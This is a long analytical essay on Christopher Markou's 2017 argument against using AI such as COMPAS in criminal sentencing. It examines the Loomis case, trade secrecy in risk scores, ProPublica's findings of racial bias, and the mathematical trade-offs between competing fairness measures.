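# Christopher Markou's case against AI in criminal sentencing

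## What Markou wrote in 2017 and how it spread

Risk assessment tools use facts about a person to estimate how likely similar people are to reoffend. Prisons, probation offices and parole boards across the United States use these tools, and in some states judges also see the results in the presentence report on a convicted defendant. One of the best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of Northpointe, now Equivant.

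Christopher Markou was a doctoral student in law at Cambridge when The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, published his article *Why using AI to sentence criminals is a dangerous idea* on 16 May 2017. He attacked the use of COMPAS in court, complaining that outsiders could not inspect the tool, that its mistakes fell more heavily on black defendants, and that courts were handing software a judgement that people should make. His example was Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whom a judge had sentenced to six years in prison after reading his COMPAS scores.

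Markou came to the subject from legal theory. His Cambridge thesis was titled "Law and Artificial Intelligence: A Systems-Theoretical Analysis", according to Aston University, where he now works. He began it in 2014 under the law professor Simon Deakin and received his doctorate in August 2018, more than a year after the essay. According to a profile by Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, he went on to a Leverhulme fellowship and a lectureship in the Cambridge law faculty, and directed a master's course on AI, law and society at King's College London.

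### How COMPAS works

Northpointe first developed COMPAS in 1998 for corrections staff. Its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes a tool that helps agencies decide where to place offenders, how closely to supervise them and what treatment to offer. The Wisconsin Supreme Court likewise wrote in its Loomis opinion, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Fairness*, that Northpointe designed the tool to support the Department of Corrections. Neither text lists setting the length of a prison term among the tool's purposes, although Northpointe did expect pretrial offices to use some of the scales when advising courts on release.

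COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and answers to an interview. Agencies have some freedom in how they conduct the interview. In *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of replies to agencies considering the product, Northpointe explains that offenders may fill in the questions alone or answer them aloud from a script, and that the whole assessment takes between ten minutes and an hour. The software also checks for defensive, careless or inconsistent answers, and flags the 5 to 10 per cent of people whose answers look most suspect.

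The output is a bar chart with three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism, each running from one to ten. It comes with a separate assessment of needs such as housing, employment and substance abuse treatment.

To reach those numbers, the software first computes a raw score from 25 items for general recidivism and 28 for violent recidivism. It then ranks the raw score against a norm group, a sample of offenders whom Northpointe has already assessed and divided into ten bands of roughly equal size. Bands one to four count as low, five to seven as medium, and eight to ten as high. In the 2012 guide's composite norm group of 7,381 people, raw scores for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87. A raw score of 0.1 put a person in band seven (medium), and 0.3 put them in band eight (high).

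A score of eight therefore means that about 70 per cent of the norm group had lower raw scores, not that the person has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. Northpointe warns in the guide that scores are only relative, so even a dangerous person could score low against a norm group of very violent offenders. The Wisconsin court also explained that COMPAS compares an individual with a similar group and does not predict the specific likelihood that this individual will reoffend. Loomis scored high on all three bars.

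Northpointe measured how well the ranking works with a statistic called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The studies in the company's guide gave values between 0.65 and about 0.74, which it called moderate to strong. At those values, the tool orders about a quarter to a third of such pairs the wrong way round. Northpointe presented COMPAS as "decision support", not as a substitute for judgement, and expected staff to override the recommended risk level in 8 to 15 per cent of cases.

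COMPAS counts as AI only on a loose definition. Northpointe's guide describes both recidivism scales as linear equations, meaning the software multiplies each item by a weight and adds up the results. The company derived the scales statistically from the records of earlier offenders, and it compares the method to the way insurers work out a driver's risk of an accident. Some writers count any statistical prediction like this as AI, and the term has no agreed definition. But Markou also called COMPAS part of "a new trend within AI research", which is hard to defend for a tool that was nearly twenty years old and had grown out of actuarial work in corrections. The label was already in use when he wrote. Phys.org's copy of the essay preserves his links, and one leads to a Wired article from April 2017 whose web address refers to courts "using AI to sentence criminals".

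His objection to secrecy still holds after the correction, because a defendant cannot check an undisclosed sum any more easily than an undisclosed neural network. The objection may even be stronger, since a sum would be much easier to publish.

### The argument of the essay

Markou opens with films, mortgages and job applications, where software already shapes people's lives. He then asks whether readers can at least agree that letting an AI determine guilt or innocence would be a step too far, and adds that it "may already be happening". But a sentencing judge sees COMPAS scores after the defendant has been convicted, and the scores concern what he might do later, not whether he is guilty. Markou confuses guilt with sentencing again further down, when he asks why societies bother to select juries of a defendant's peers. American juries mostly decide guilt and leave the sentence to the judge.

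His first piece of evidence is a remark by John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States. Someone at a public event asked Roberts whether he could foresee smart machines helping with fact finding in court or even with judicial decisions. Roberts replied that the day had come and that it was putting "a significant strain" on the judiciary. Markou suggests that Roberts "might have been referring" to the Loomis case, but Roberts names no case, court or tool in the exchange Markou quotes.

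The essay then turns to Loomis, who had fled the police in a stolen car and argued that he could not challenge a recommendation because he could not examine how it worked. Markou quotes the prosecutor, who cited a high risk of violence and recidivism, and the judge, who told Loomis that the COMPAS assessment had identified him as a high risk to the community. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a lower court's sentence, though Markou mistakenly says it convicted Loomis. He more convincingly questions the reassurance that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score, asking "But how can we know that for sure?" and what biases come into play when a supposedly smart system suggests an answer to a judge.

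Markou is less careful about what the tool takes in. He writes that the report on Loomis might include race, gender identity, browsing habits and "measurements of his skull", because "we don't know". The skull is a joke, but more was known about the inputs than he implies. The Wisconsin opinion had named the two sources of data, and Northpointe's 2012 guide lists the scales one by one, from financial problems to criminal associates. The company did not disclose how the tool weighs its factors.

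Markou next claims that such systems are used more widely than the public can tell. He writes that his own research indicates several jurisdictions were running closed trials of systems like COMPAS and could not announce where or when. He names no jurisdiction and links to no document, so the claim rests on his word. Nowhere else in the essay does he offer his own findings; the rest draws on reporting and court papers already published by others.

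After discussing sentencing, Markou turns to criminal investigation and VALCRI, a system that searches texts, laboratory reports and police documents for connections that a crime analyst might want to follow up. West Midlands Police in England was about to test it for three years on some 6.5 million anonymised records, and police in Antwerp were already running a similar trial. VALCRI doesn't score people for courts, but Markou uses it to show that software enters a case long before sentencing. He adds little beyond a warning that earlier projects of this sort had been "problematic". In the Phys.org copy, the warning is about projects that used anonymised data, whereas the version now on The Conversation refers to AI and deep learning projects with massive data sets. Someone evidently revised the sentence after Phys.org copied it.

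Markou discusses racial bias in a short paragraph. He cites the news organisation ProPublica, which had found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants in one Florida county as likely reoffenders far more often than white ones. He also cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whose work he summarises as showing that AI systems can inherit their makers' prejudices.

The essay centres on what Markou calls the "black boxing" of the legal system. He argues that law depends on "continuity of information, transparency and ability to review". Human courts make mistakes, but over time they learn from them and refine their practice. This is the best part of the case because it gives a reason for openness beyond fairness to one defendant. A court that cannot see why a score came out as it did cannot learn from the cases in which the score was wrong. Markou also worries that start-ups will race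 to sell courts whatever they can build fastest and cheapest while keeping it exclusive.

Markou concedes more in the essay than its headline suggests. He writes that there was "nothing 'illegal'" about what the Wisconsin court did, that it was "just a bad idea under the circumstances", and that other courts were free to do the same. He would consider an open-source version of COMPAS, which outsiders could review, an improvement. He sees "genuine opportunity" in AI, provided that governments first raise standards in the justice system and do not use software as an excuse for failing to invest in that system. He admits that he has no perfect solutions. He closes by asking in what context and for what purpose a court uses any such software, and under what meaningful oversight. He advises readers to be very sceptical until someone can answer these questions "with certainty".

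Certainty is a severe standard, and human sentencing would be unlikely to meet it. Markou says a few paragraphs earlier that the law has never demanded perfection. Still, he asks for a set of conditions rather than a ban.

### The companion essay

A month earlier Markou had published *We could soon face a robot crimewave* (2017), also in The Conversation. Most of it concerns whether a machine could have a guilty mind and how a state might punish one, but two passages bear on the later essay. In one, he defines law as a system for "stabilising people's expectations", an idea from the systems theory of his thesis. This helps to explain why an unexplained score troubled him, because people cannot form expectations about a rule that nobody will show them. In the other, he argues that a court trying to establish a machine's intent would have to "examine the code", much the same demand that he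 would soon make of COMPAS. The tone is more relaxed than in the later essay, though. He writes that law tends to overreact to new technology and then catch up, and gives the ownership of airspace after the Wright brothers as an example.

Markou seems to have written no other essay on courts or policing in that period. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'Christopher Markou'* lists the robot crime piece with one on robot rights and one on Neuralink, a company that wants to connect brains to computers.

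### Reprints, headlines and a misattribution

The Conversation lets other outlets republish its articles free of charge, and the sentencing essay spread quickly. Phys.org, a science news site, republished it under the original title on the day it appeared. Discover magazine's version, titled *Are We Ready for Robot Judges?*, has the same date. On 22 May the Information Law and Policy Centre in London posted it as a guest contribution, introducing it as an essay on whether algorithms should decide "questions of guilt or innocence".

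The World Economic Forum's copy is now headed *Why using AI in sentencing criminals might be a bad idea*. This may be a later, softer version of the heading. The page's address still contains "is a bad idea", and on 19 May the Lifeboat Foundation's blog posted the opening paragraphs as *AI sentencing criminals is a bad idea. This is why* (2017).

None of these headings fits the essay very well. The word "dangerous" doesn't appear in its body, where Markou uses "bad" and "terrible". "Might be a bad idea" is too weak, because Markou wanted people to resist black boxing "forcefully". Discover's heading about robot judges is even less accurate, since COMPAS only provides a number to a human judge, who passes sentence. Markou is partly to blame for that heading and for the London introduction, because both follow from his first paragraph.

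At least one later writer credited Markou with a comparison that is not in his essay. In *Artificially intelligent judge, jury, and executioner*, the futurist Richard van Hooijdonk says Markou worries that such tools mean a return to "star-chambers", after the English royal court whose name came to stand for secret and arbitrary justice. Van Hooijdonk also quotes two passages from the essay accurately.

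Markou's essay was widely syndicated, but there is little sign that it had much influence. Outlets could reprint it at almost no cost and without endorsing it, and the World Economic Forum and the London centre both added a note that the views were not their own. The reprints reached readers of science news, business commentary and legal blogs within days, but their number doesn't show how many people the essay persuaded. *Sentencing by Computer* (2018), an article by the law professors Bagaric and Wolf, argues that computers could sentence more fairly than judges and cites the essay in a footnote as its source for the Roberts remark.

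## Secrecy and the right to challenge a score

Markou argues that the law needs information people can review, and concludes that a defendant cannot contest a score when the method behind COMPAS is secret. Few lawyers would dispute this need, since American courts had long given defendants a right to see the material a judge uses to sentence them. But Loomis saw more of his assessment than the essay suggests and could contest some of it, though he could not see how the software weighed his answers.

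### The case against Eric Loomis

In February 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Loomis with five crimes, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's main opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) lists the charges as recklessly endangering safety, fleeing a traffic officer, operating a vehicle without its owner's consent, and two firearms offences. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing and to driving without consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets the judge consider them at sentencing, up to the maximum sentence for the crimes the defendant has admitted. For Loomis that was seventeen and a half years.

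Markou mentions the flight from the police and the stolen car but leaves out the shooting. The trial judge, Scott Horne, did not believe Loomis's account and told him that he would view the shooting charges as "a serious, aggravating factor".

Horne ordered a presentence report, which had Loomis's high COMPAS scores attached. The report included a warning that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nonetheless called the scores factors in determining the appropriate sentence. Horne cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He imposed consecutive sentences of four years for fleeing and seven for the car. Of the eleven years, six were to be in confinement and five under supervision in the community.

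Loomis then asked for a new sentencing hearing, and Horne refused. On 13 July 2016 the state Supreme Court affirmed that refusal.

### Three claims of unfair procedure

Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), argued in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* that the use of COMPAS had denied Loomis due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. In Wisconsin, this includes the right to be sentenced on accurate information. Rosenberg relied on Gardner v. Florida, a 1977 case in which a trial judge had imposed a death sentence partly because of material in a presentence report that the lawyers never saw. The US Supreme Court found that this denied the defendant due process because he had no chance to deny or explain the material. A Wisconsin appeals court later applied the same reasoning to lesser penalties.

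Bradley called the comparison with Gardner "imperfect". The judge in Gardner had read material that the defendant had not seen, whereas Horne and Loomis had the same COMPAS report. It listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's criminal history, and the answers recorded twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could check those answers and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

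Rosenberg had already tried to answer this point in *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2016). He wrote that defendants can dispute a statement in an ordinary presentence report, but they cannot dispute a score without knowing how their answers produced it. According to a Department of Corrections manual he quoted, the training for staff who carry out the assessments had not covered the weights, and staff were to consult a supervisor if a court wanted testimony about them. He also cited a Texas court's remark that another company's undisclosed test might be mathematics or one of Harry Potter's potions.

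Loomis's second claim was that COMPAS had led Horne to sentence him as a member of a group. The court agreed that a sentence resting mainly on the score would raise this problem. Bradley gave the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision, who will score medium or high for violence despite never having committed a violent offence. But she thought a score could help a judge reach an individual sentence if the judge weighed it alongside everything else. The state's lawyers, Schimel and Remington (2016), had gone further in *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent*, arguing that statistical evidence has a better record than a judge's intuition.

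The last claim concerned gender, which COMPAS takes into account, though neither side could establish how. The state thought the tool assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with a norm group of the same sex. Loomis thought it treated gender as a cause of crime. The court did not decide who was right, but held that taking gender into account makes the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often on average. It added that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender. Loomis had not brought a claim under the equal protection clause, so the court did not have to decide whether the clause permits the use of an accurate generalisation about men.

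The ruling is least convincing on gender, because the justices approved its use as a factor without knowing how the software used it. Markou doesn't mention this part of the ruling, although it would have supported his case better than his joke about skull measurements.

### Limits, cautions and two separate opinions

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but restricted their use. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. A judge who considers them must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The scores may help a judge divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether supervision would work, and set its conditions.

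It is hard to see how a judge could keep to all of this. An offender who is too dangerous to supervise in the community usually goes to prison, so a score that bears on supervision also bears on imprisonment.

Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must also carry a written warning with five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and arrives at scores.
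- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools also need constant monitoring as populations change.
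- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge can learn from the caution about trade secrecy that information is missing, but not how far to discount the score as a result. The company's own notice of the ruling, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, is headed "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing" and lists none of the five cautions.

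Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. She wrote that considering a score means weighing it with other factors, while relying on it means depending on it. Due process permits a judge to consider a score but not to rely on it. According to Rosenberg's opening brief, the Court of Appeals found that Horne had relied on COMPAS, but Roggensack thought he had "merely mentioned" it.

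Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority too, but complained that the court did not understand the tool. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. Northpointe offered a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without comment. "The court needed all the help it could get," Abrahamson wrote. She would have required trial judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it.

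Her account complicates Markou's picture of a company keeping information from a court, because the justices were partly responsible for their own ignorance. Northpointe did withhold its weights, and nothing suggests that its brief would have revealed them.

### What Loomis could not contest

Markou writes that details of the COMPAS report "remain sealed", but Bradley's opinion quotes several of Loomis's answers. Markou also refers to the software's "recommendation", but in Wisconsin the recommendation comes from the officer who writes the presentence report. Rosenberg's reply brief cites a department instruction to integrate the risk score into it. So an officer stood between the software and the judge, although the officer did not know the software's weights either.

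A narrower objection than Markou's still holds. Loomis could show that an answer was false, but he could not show that the false answer had changed his score or that a true answer had been given too much weight.

Loomis's own sentencing shows that a defendant can challenge a judge's reasoning when it is open. In a separate drug case sentenced at the same time, Judge Horne said aloud that he held it against Loomis that someone had died after taking pills from him. The parties later agreed that the death had no connection with what Loomis had done, and Horne changed the sentence in that case. If COMPAS had given too much weight to one of the twelve arrests, nobody in the courtroom could have noticed.

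The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and two colleagues at Duke University describe a case in which this gap did harm, in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018). A parole board turned down a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez after a data error in his COMPAS assessment. By their account, he noticed the error only afterwards and could not get the decision changed because he could not prove that the error had affected his score. Rodríguez had access to the answers, which the Wisconsin court thought was sufficient protection for Loomis.

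The best reply to Markou is that outsiders can test a tool without seeing inside it, by comparing its scores with what people later did. New York's criminal justice agency did this in 2012 and called the results satisfactory. But in California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, and a 2010 study found that the general scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. Such studies can show whether a tool works across thousands of people, which matters more to public safety than any single score, but a defendant cannot use them to find out whether the software miscalculated his own score.

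Some philosophers give transparency much less weight. In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, Thomsen (2020) defends fully automated sentencing in principle and finds the usual worries about transparency unpersuasive or irrelevant. But his argument is about well-designed systems, and a court first has to find out whether its system is well designed.

### Would an open version help?

The best evidence for Markou's open-source remedy comes from Rudin and colleagues, who tried to do without it. They set out to reconstruct part of the formula from records in Broward County, Florida, and began with Northpointe's published description of the violence score:

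Violence score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

Each w is an undisclosed weight, which may differ from item to item. Under this formula, each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. People arrested for the first time who have no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age. Those lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

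Rudin, Wang and Coker estimated that the raw violence score fell with age along a curve, by about 0.2 a year for people under 22 but only 0.025 a year for people over 48. The curve is a conjecture, since only Northpointe can confirm it and the researchers had none of the questionnaire answers on work, education or drug use. Northpointe made it more plausible by replying that its guide gave only an informal description and that the proper transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. "It is an equation!" they answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). A defendant who had obtained the weights and put them into the published formula would probably have got the wrong score.

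Experts made other mistakes about what goes into the scores. According to Schimel and Remington, Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the scores used only age, age at first offence and criminal history. The published formula also includes work and education. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that COMPAS was based on 137 variables. The company, equivant, had already objected to that figure in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, explaining that most of the 137 questions concern needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score used at most 26 of them.

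They also found people with long records and very low scores. One man with forty prior charges, including armed robbery, had the lowest possible score for violence. The researchers suspected that someone had entered data wrongly or omitted it, but they could not tell without the formula. Their own records may also have been wrong.

An open tool could use a simpler model than COMPAS. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues give an even simpler rule, which a computer found by searching through data. It predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, for men aged 19 or 20, and for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three priors. They do not recommend using it, and a rule that counts being a young man against a defendant would raise Loomis's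 complaint about gender again, but anyone could see that the rule does this and object. Rudin and colleagues report that simple models of this kind predict reoffending as accurately as complicated ones on several datasets, including Broward County's.

If that is right, the courts gain no accuracy from secrecy. Trade secrets are supposed to reward companies for building better tools, but researchers had built equally good ones and published them. *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2020) reports that some American states already use transparent arithmetic scoring for parole decisions.

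Disclosing how a score is calculated would also help the judge. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, observed that the Wisconsin court told judges to use their discretion with COMPAS, although the judges understood the calculation no better than the defence did. A judge who wants to allow for a new drug treatment programme, for example, needs to know how much the score already reflects drug use.

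Openness would not prevent mistakes. Rudin and colleagues describe a Californian case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system, and the man killed a bystander after his release. Their research also deals mainly with pretrial release and parole, where the risk of a new offence is almost the only consideration. Sentencing has other purposes, such as punishment and deterrence, which no risk formula addresses, however readable it is. Markou's remedy would let a defendant check the score, but a judge would still have to decide whether the score should affect the sentence.

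### Disclosure since 2017

On 26 June 2017, six weeks after Markou's essay appeared, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal. The refusal set no precedent and left the Wisconsin ruling in place. In *Algorithms in the Justice System*, Adams Bhatti and Sargeant read that ruling as rejecting a defendant's right to examine the algorithm. That fairly describes its effect, but Loomis had asked for a new sentencing hearing without COMPAS, not for a copy of the formula. The Wisconsin justices did not decide whether a court could order Northpointe to show the weights to a defence expert in confidence.

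Other states have given defendants more access. In State v. Walls (2017), a defendant had seen only a summary of his assessment on a different tool, and the Kansas Court of Appeals held that due process entitled him to the details. That gave him roughly the access Loomis already had. Idaho went further in 2019 with a law that opens the workings of pretrial release tools to public inspection and stops their makers from using trade secrecy to resist a defendant's request for evidence. In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered a company to let the defence examine the source code of its DNA analysis software under a protective order. The case did not involve risk scores, but it shows that a court can let a defendant's expert test software while still protecting the trade secret.

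In 2020 Rudin and colleagues reported that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would protect its ownership without secrecy. The company also said that every agency using its tools already had full access to the variables and scoring. If that was true of Wisconsin, the state had information that its own assessors, its judges and Loomis all lacked.

Another approach is to make judges examine a tool before they admit its scores. The University of Surrey's *AI sentencing tools need to be closely scrutinised, says new study* describes a paper that proposes they ask whether the tool is relevant to the case, reliable, and able to distinguish reoffenders from others. American courts ask similar questions about expert evidence at trial. Loomis had doubted that COMPAS would pass such a test, and the Wisconsin court replied that the rules of evidence do not apply at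 sentencing.

In Wisconsin the 2016 ruling still governs. A presentence report with COMPAS scores must carry the warnings but need not disclose the weights.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. Other AI tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending count as high-risk. Their makers must document how they work and explain to the authorities how to interpret the output, but do not have to publish the tools' weights. People seriously affected by a resulting decision can ask what part the system played. The main high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for tools of this kind. The Act may not cover a tool like COMPAS,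 since a fixed formula of weighted answers may not meet its definition of AI.

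## Racial bias and what the numbers show

Markou bases his charge of racial bias on Joanna Bryson's research and a quotation from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 study of Broward County, Florida. He describes the study almost accurately but misreports Bryson's research. He also omits Northpointe's reply and mathematical work from the months before his essay that explained how ProPublica's and Northpointe's numbers could both be correct.

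### What ProPublica counted

The journalists used Florida's open-records law to obtain two years of COMPAS scores from the Broward County sheriff, covering 18,610 people. The county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so the journalists kept only the 11,757 people with pretrial scores. They then searched court, jail and prison records for new offences, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent had errors. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

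For the error rates, ProPublica used 7,214 people and excluded anyone with less than two years of follow-up. It treated any score of five or more, which takes in both the medium and high bands, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These were the results for the two largest groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
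| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders with a low score) | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value (share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |

Some critics objected that a medium score is too low to count as a prediction of crime. But ProPublica had also done the analysis counting only high scores, and the gap was proportionally wider. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 16 per cent of black defendants had scored high, compared with 5 per cent of white defendants.

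Age and criminal record explain part of the difference. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed data on the same defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

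Markou quotes ProPublica as finding that black defendants were far more likely to be "incorrectly judged to be at a higher rate of recidivism". The original has "risk", not "rate", but the slip is harmless. More importantly, he leaves out the second half of the sentence, where ProPublica reports that white defendants were more likely to get a low score by mistake. Including it would have strengthened his case, because it shows that errors in defendants' favor were also unequal between the two groups.

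He also doesn't mention that Broward used the scores before trial. ProPublica did not examine sentences, and later writers have missed this. *Algorithmic fairness*, an August 2025 paper on regulation, retells the study and adds that more white reoffenders received lighter sentences or parole as a result. ProPublica did not examine parole decisions either, and it had discarded the parole scores.

### Northpointe's reply

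The company reanalysed ProPublica's data, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Its defence rests on the last row of the table. Among defendants whom COMPAS gave a medium or high score, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. An official can therefore take a score of seven to mean roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Statisticians call this predictive parity.

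ProPublica had published these two percentages itself, so the dispute was over which row of the table a fair tool should equalise, not over the data.

The tool's clearest failure in Broward, by Northpointe's standard, was in how it scored women. ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of women in the high-risk band reoffended within two years, against 61.2 per cent of men, so the label overstated women's risk compared with men's. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but the county did not use it. The finding supports the Wisconsin court's view that a tool is more accurate when it takes gender into account.

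### Why both sides could be right

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A and 30 per cent of group B will reoffend. In each group, the tool labels 60 per cent of the future reoffenders high-risk. Of the people given that label, 60 per cent reoffend in both groups, so the tool is fair by Northpointe's test.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
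| Will reoffend and have a high-risk label | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone with a high-risk label | 500 | 300 |
| Have the label but will not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk as someone in group B who also will not. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool labels more of its members high-risk. This produces more mistaken labels, spread over a smaller number of people who will not reoffend.

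Chouldechova gives the general relationship:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate. Reoffenders correctly labelled high risk make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, (1 − PPV)/PPV people are wrongly labelled high risk. Multiplying these two numbers gives the share of the group wrongly labelled high risk, and dividing that by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

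By the same formula, if black defendants in Broward had had the white group's predictive value and false negative rate, their higher rate of rearrest alone would have raised their false positive rate from 23 to about 38 per cent. The actual figure was 45 per cent, mostly because COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 72 per cent of black reoffenders and only 52 per cent of white ones. A single cut-off also tends to produce that gap, because more people in the group with the higher rate of rearrest score above it.

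Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions:

- A given score should correspond to the same chance of reoffending in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.

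A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can come close only if one of those conditions nearly holds. Northpointe could not have avoided this constraint by writing better software.

A county could still choose which kind of equality to give up. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping predictive value equal, would mean missing about 70 per cent of black reoffenders instead of 28 per cent. Setting different cut-offs for the two groups can even out the error rates with a modest loss of predictive value, and she thinks that accepting unequal predictive values may sometimes be the best course. But officials would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

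The choice should depend on what a high score leads to. A false positive may do little harm if it leads to a place on a treatment programme, but the harm is obvious if it leads to a longer sentence. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labelled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the groups by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With Broward's rates and a one-year difference between those penalties, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

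No court in the study sentenced this way, and the Wisconsin ruling forbids it. Still, the example shows why ProPublica's measure suits an argument about punishment better than Northpointe's.

### Where the bias comes from

All of these calculations use arrests as a stand-in for offences. Chouldechova points out that American police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in the FBI's 2015 figures, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch black offenders more often than white ones, which cannot be determined from the Broward data, the real difference in reoffending is smaller than 51 against 39 per cent, and Northpointe's predictive values may not be equal after all.

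A difference in average scores does not prove bias either. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) studied another tool, which federal probation officers use, and attributed 66 per cent of the gap between black and white offenders' scores to criminal history. They argue that criminal history is not a stand-in for race. But they also measured reoffending by later arrests, so the doubt about policing applies to their study too.

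Markou writes that Bryson's work shows AI systems "can inherit the racial and gender biases of those who create them", but the work did not find this. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) examined GloVe, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers based on how people use it in a large body of web text. Words that people use in similar ways end up close together. The researchers measured these distances and compared them with results from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect unconscious bias.

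The program had learned many of the same associations. Some were harmless, such as those about flowers and insects, while others linked African American names with unpleasant words. Some were accurate. Bryson (2016) explains on her blog that the gender association of a job's name had a 90 per cent correlation with the proportion of men and women who do that job.

The prejudice came from the text, and so from the many people who wrote it. Bryson made the point herself in The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence is learning how to be sexist and racist from us*, a report published a month before Markou's essay: "This is showing we're prejudiced and that AI is learning it." Few readers would stretch "those who create them" to cover everyone who writes on the web. A company could replace prejudiced programmers, but even an entirely fair-minded team would get the same associations from the same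 text.

Bryson's research applies to COMPAS only by analogy, because COMPAS does not learn from web text. The analogy is good, though, because the offender records behind the COMPAS scales reflect decisions by police and courts as well as what the offenders did. If Markou had described Bryson's finding correctly, he would have arrived at this argument, which is stronger than the one he made.

### How accurate the scores are

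The error rates would matter less if COMPAS were very accurate. ProPublica found that 61 per cent of people with a medium or high score for general recidivism reoffended within two years. For violent recidivism, on which Loomis also scored high, the figure was only 20 per cent.

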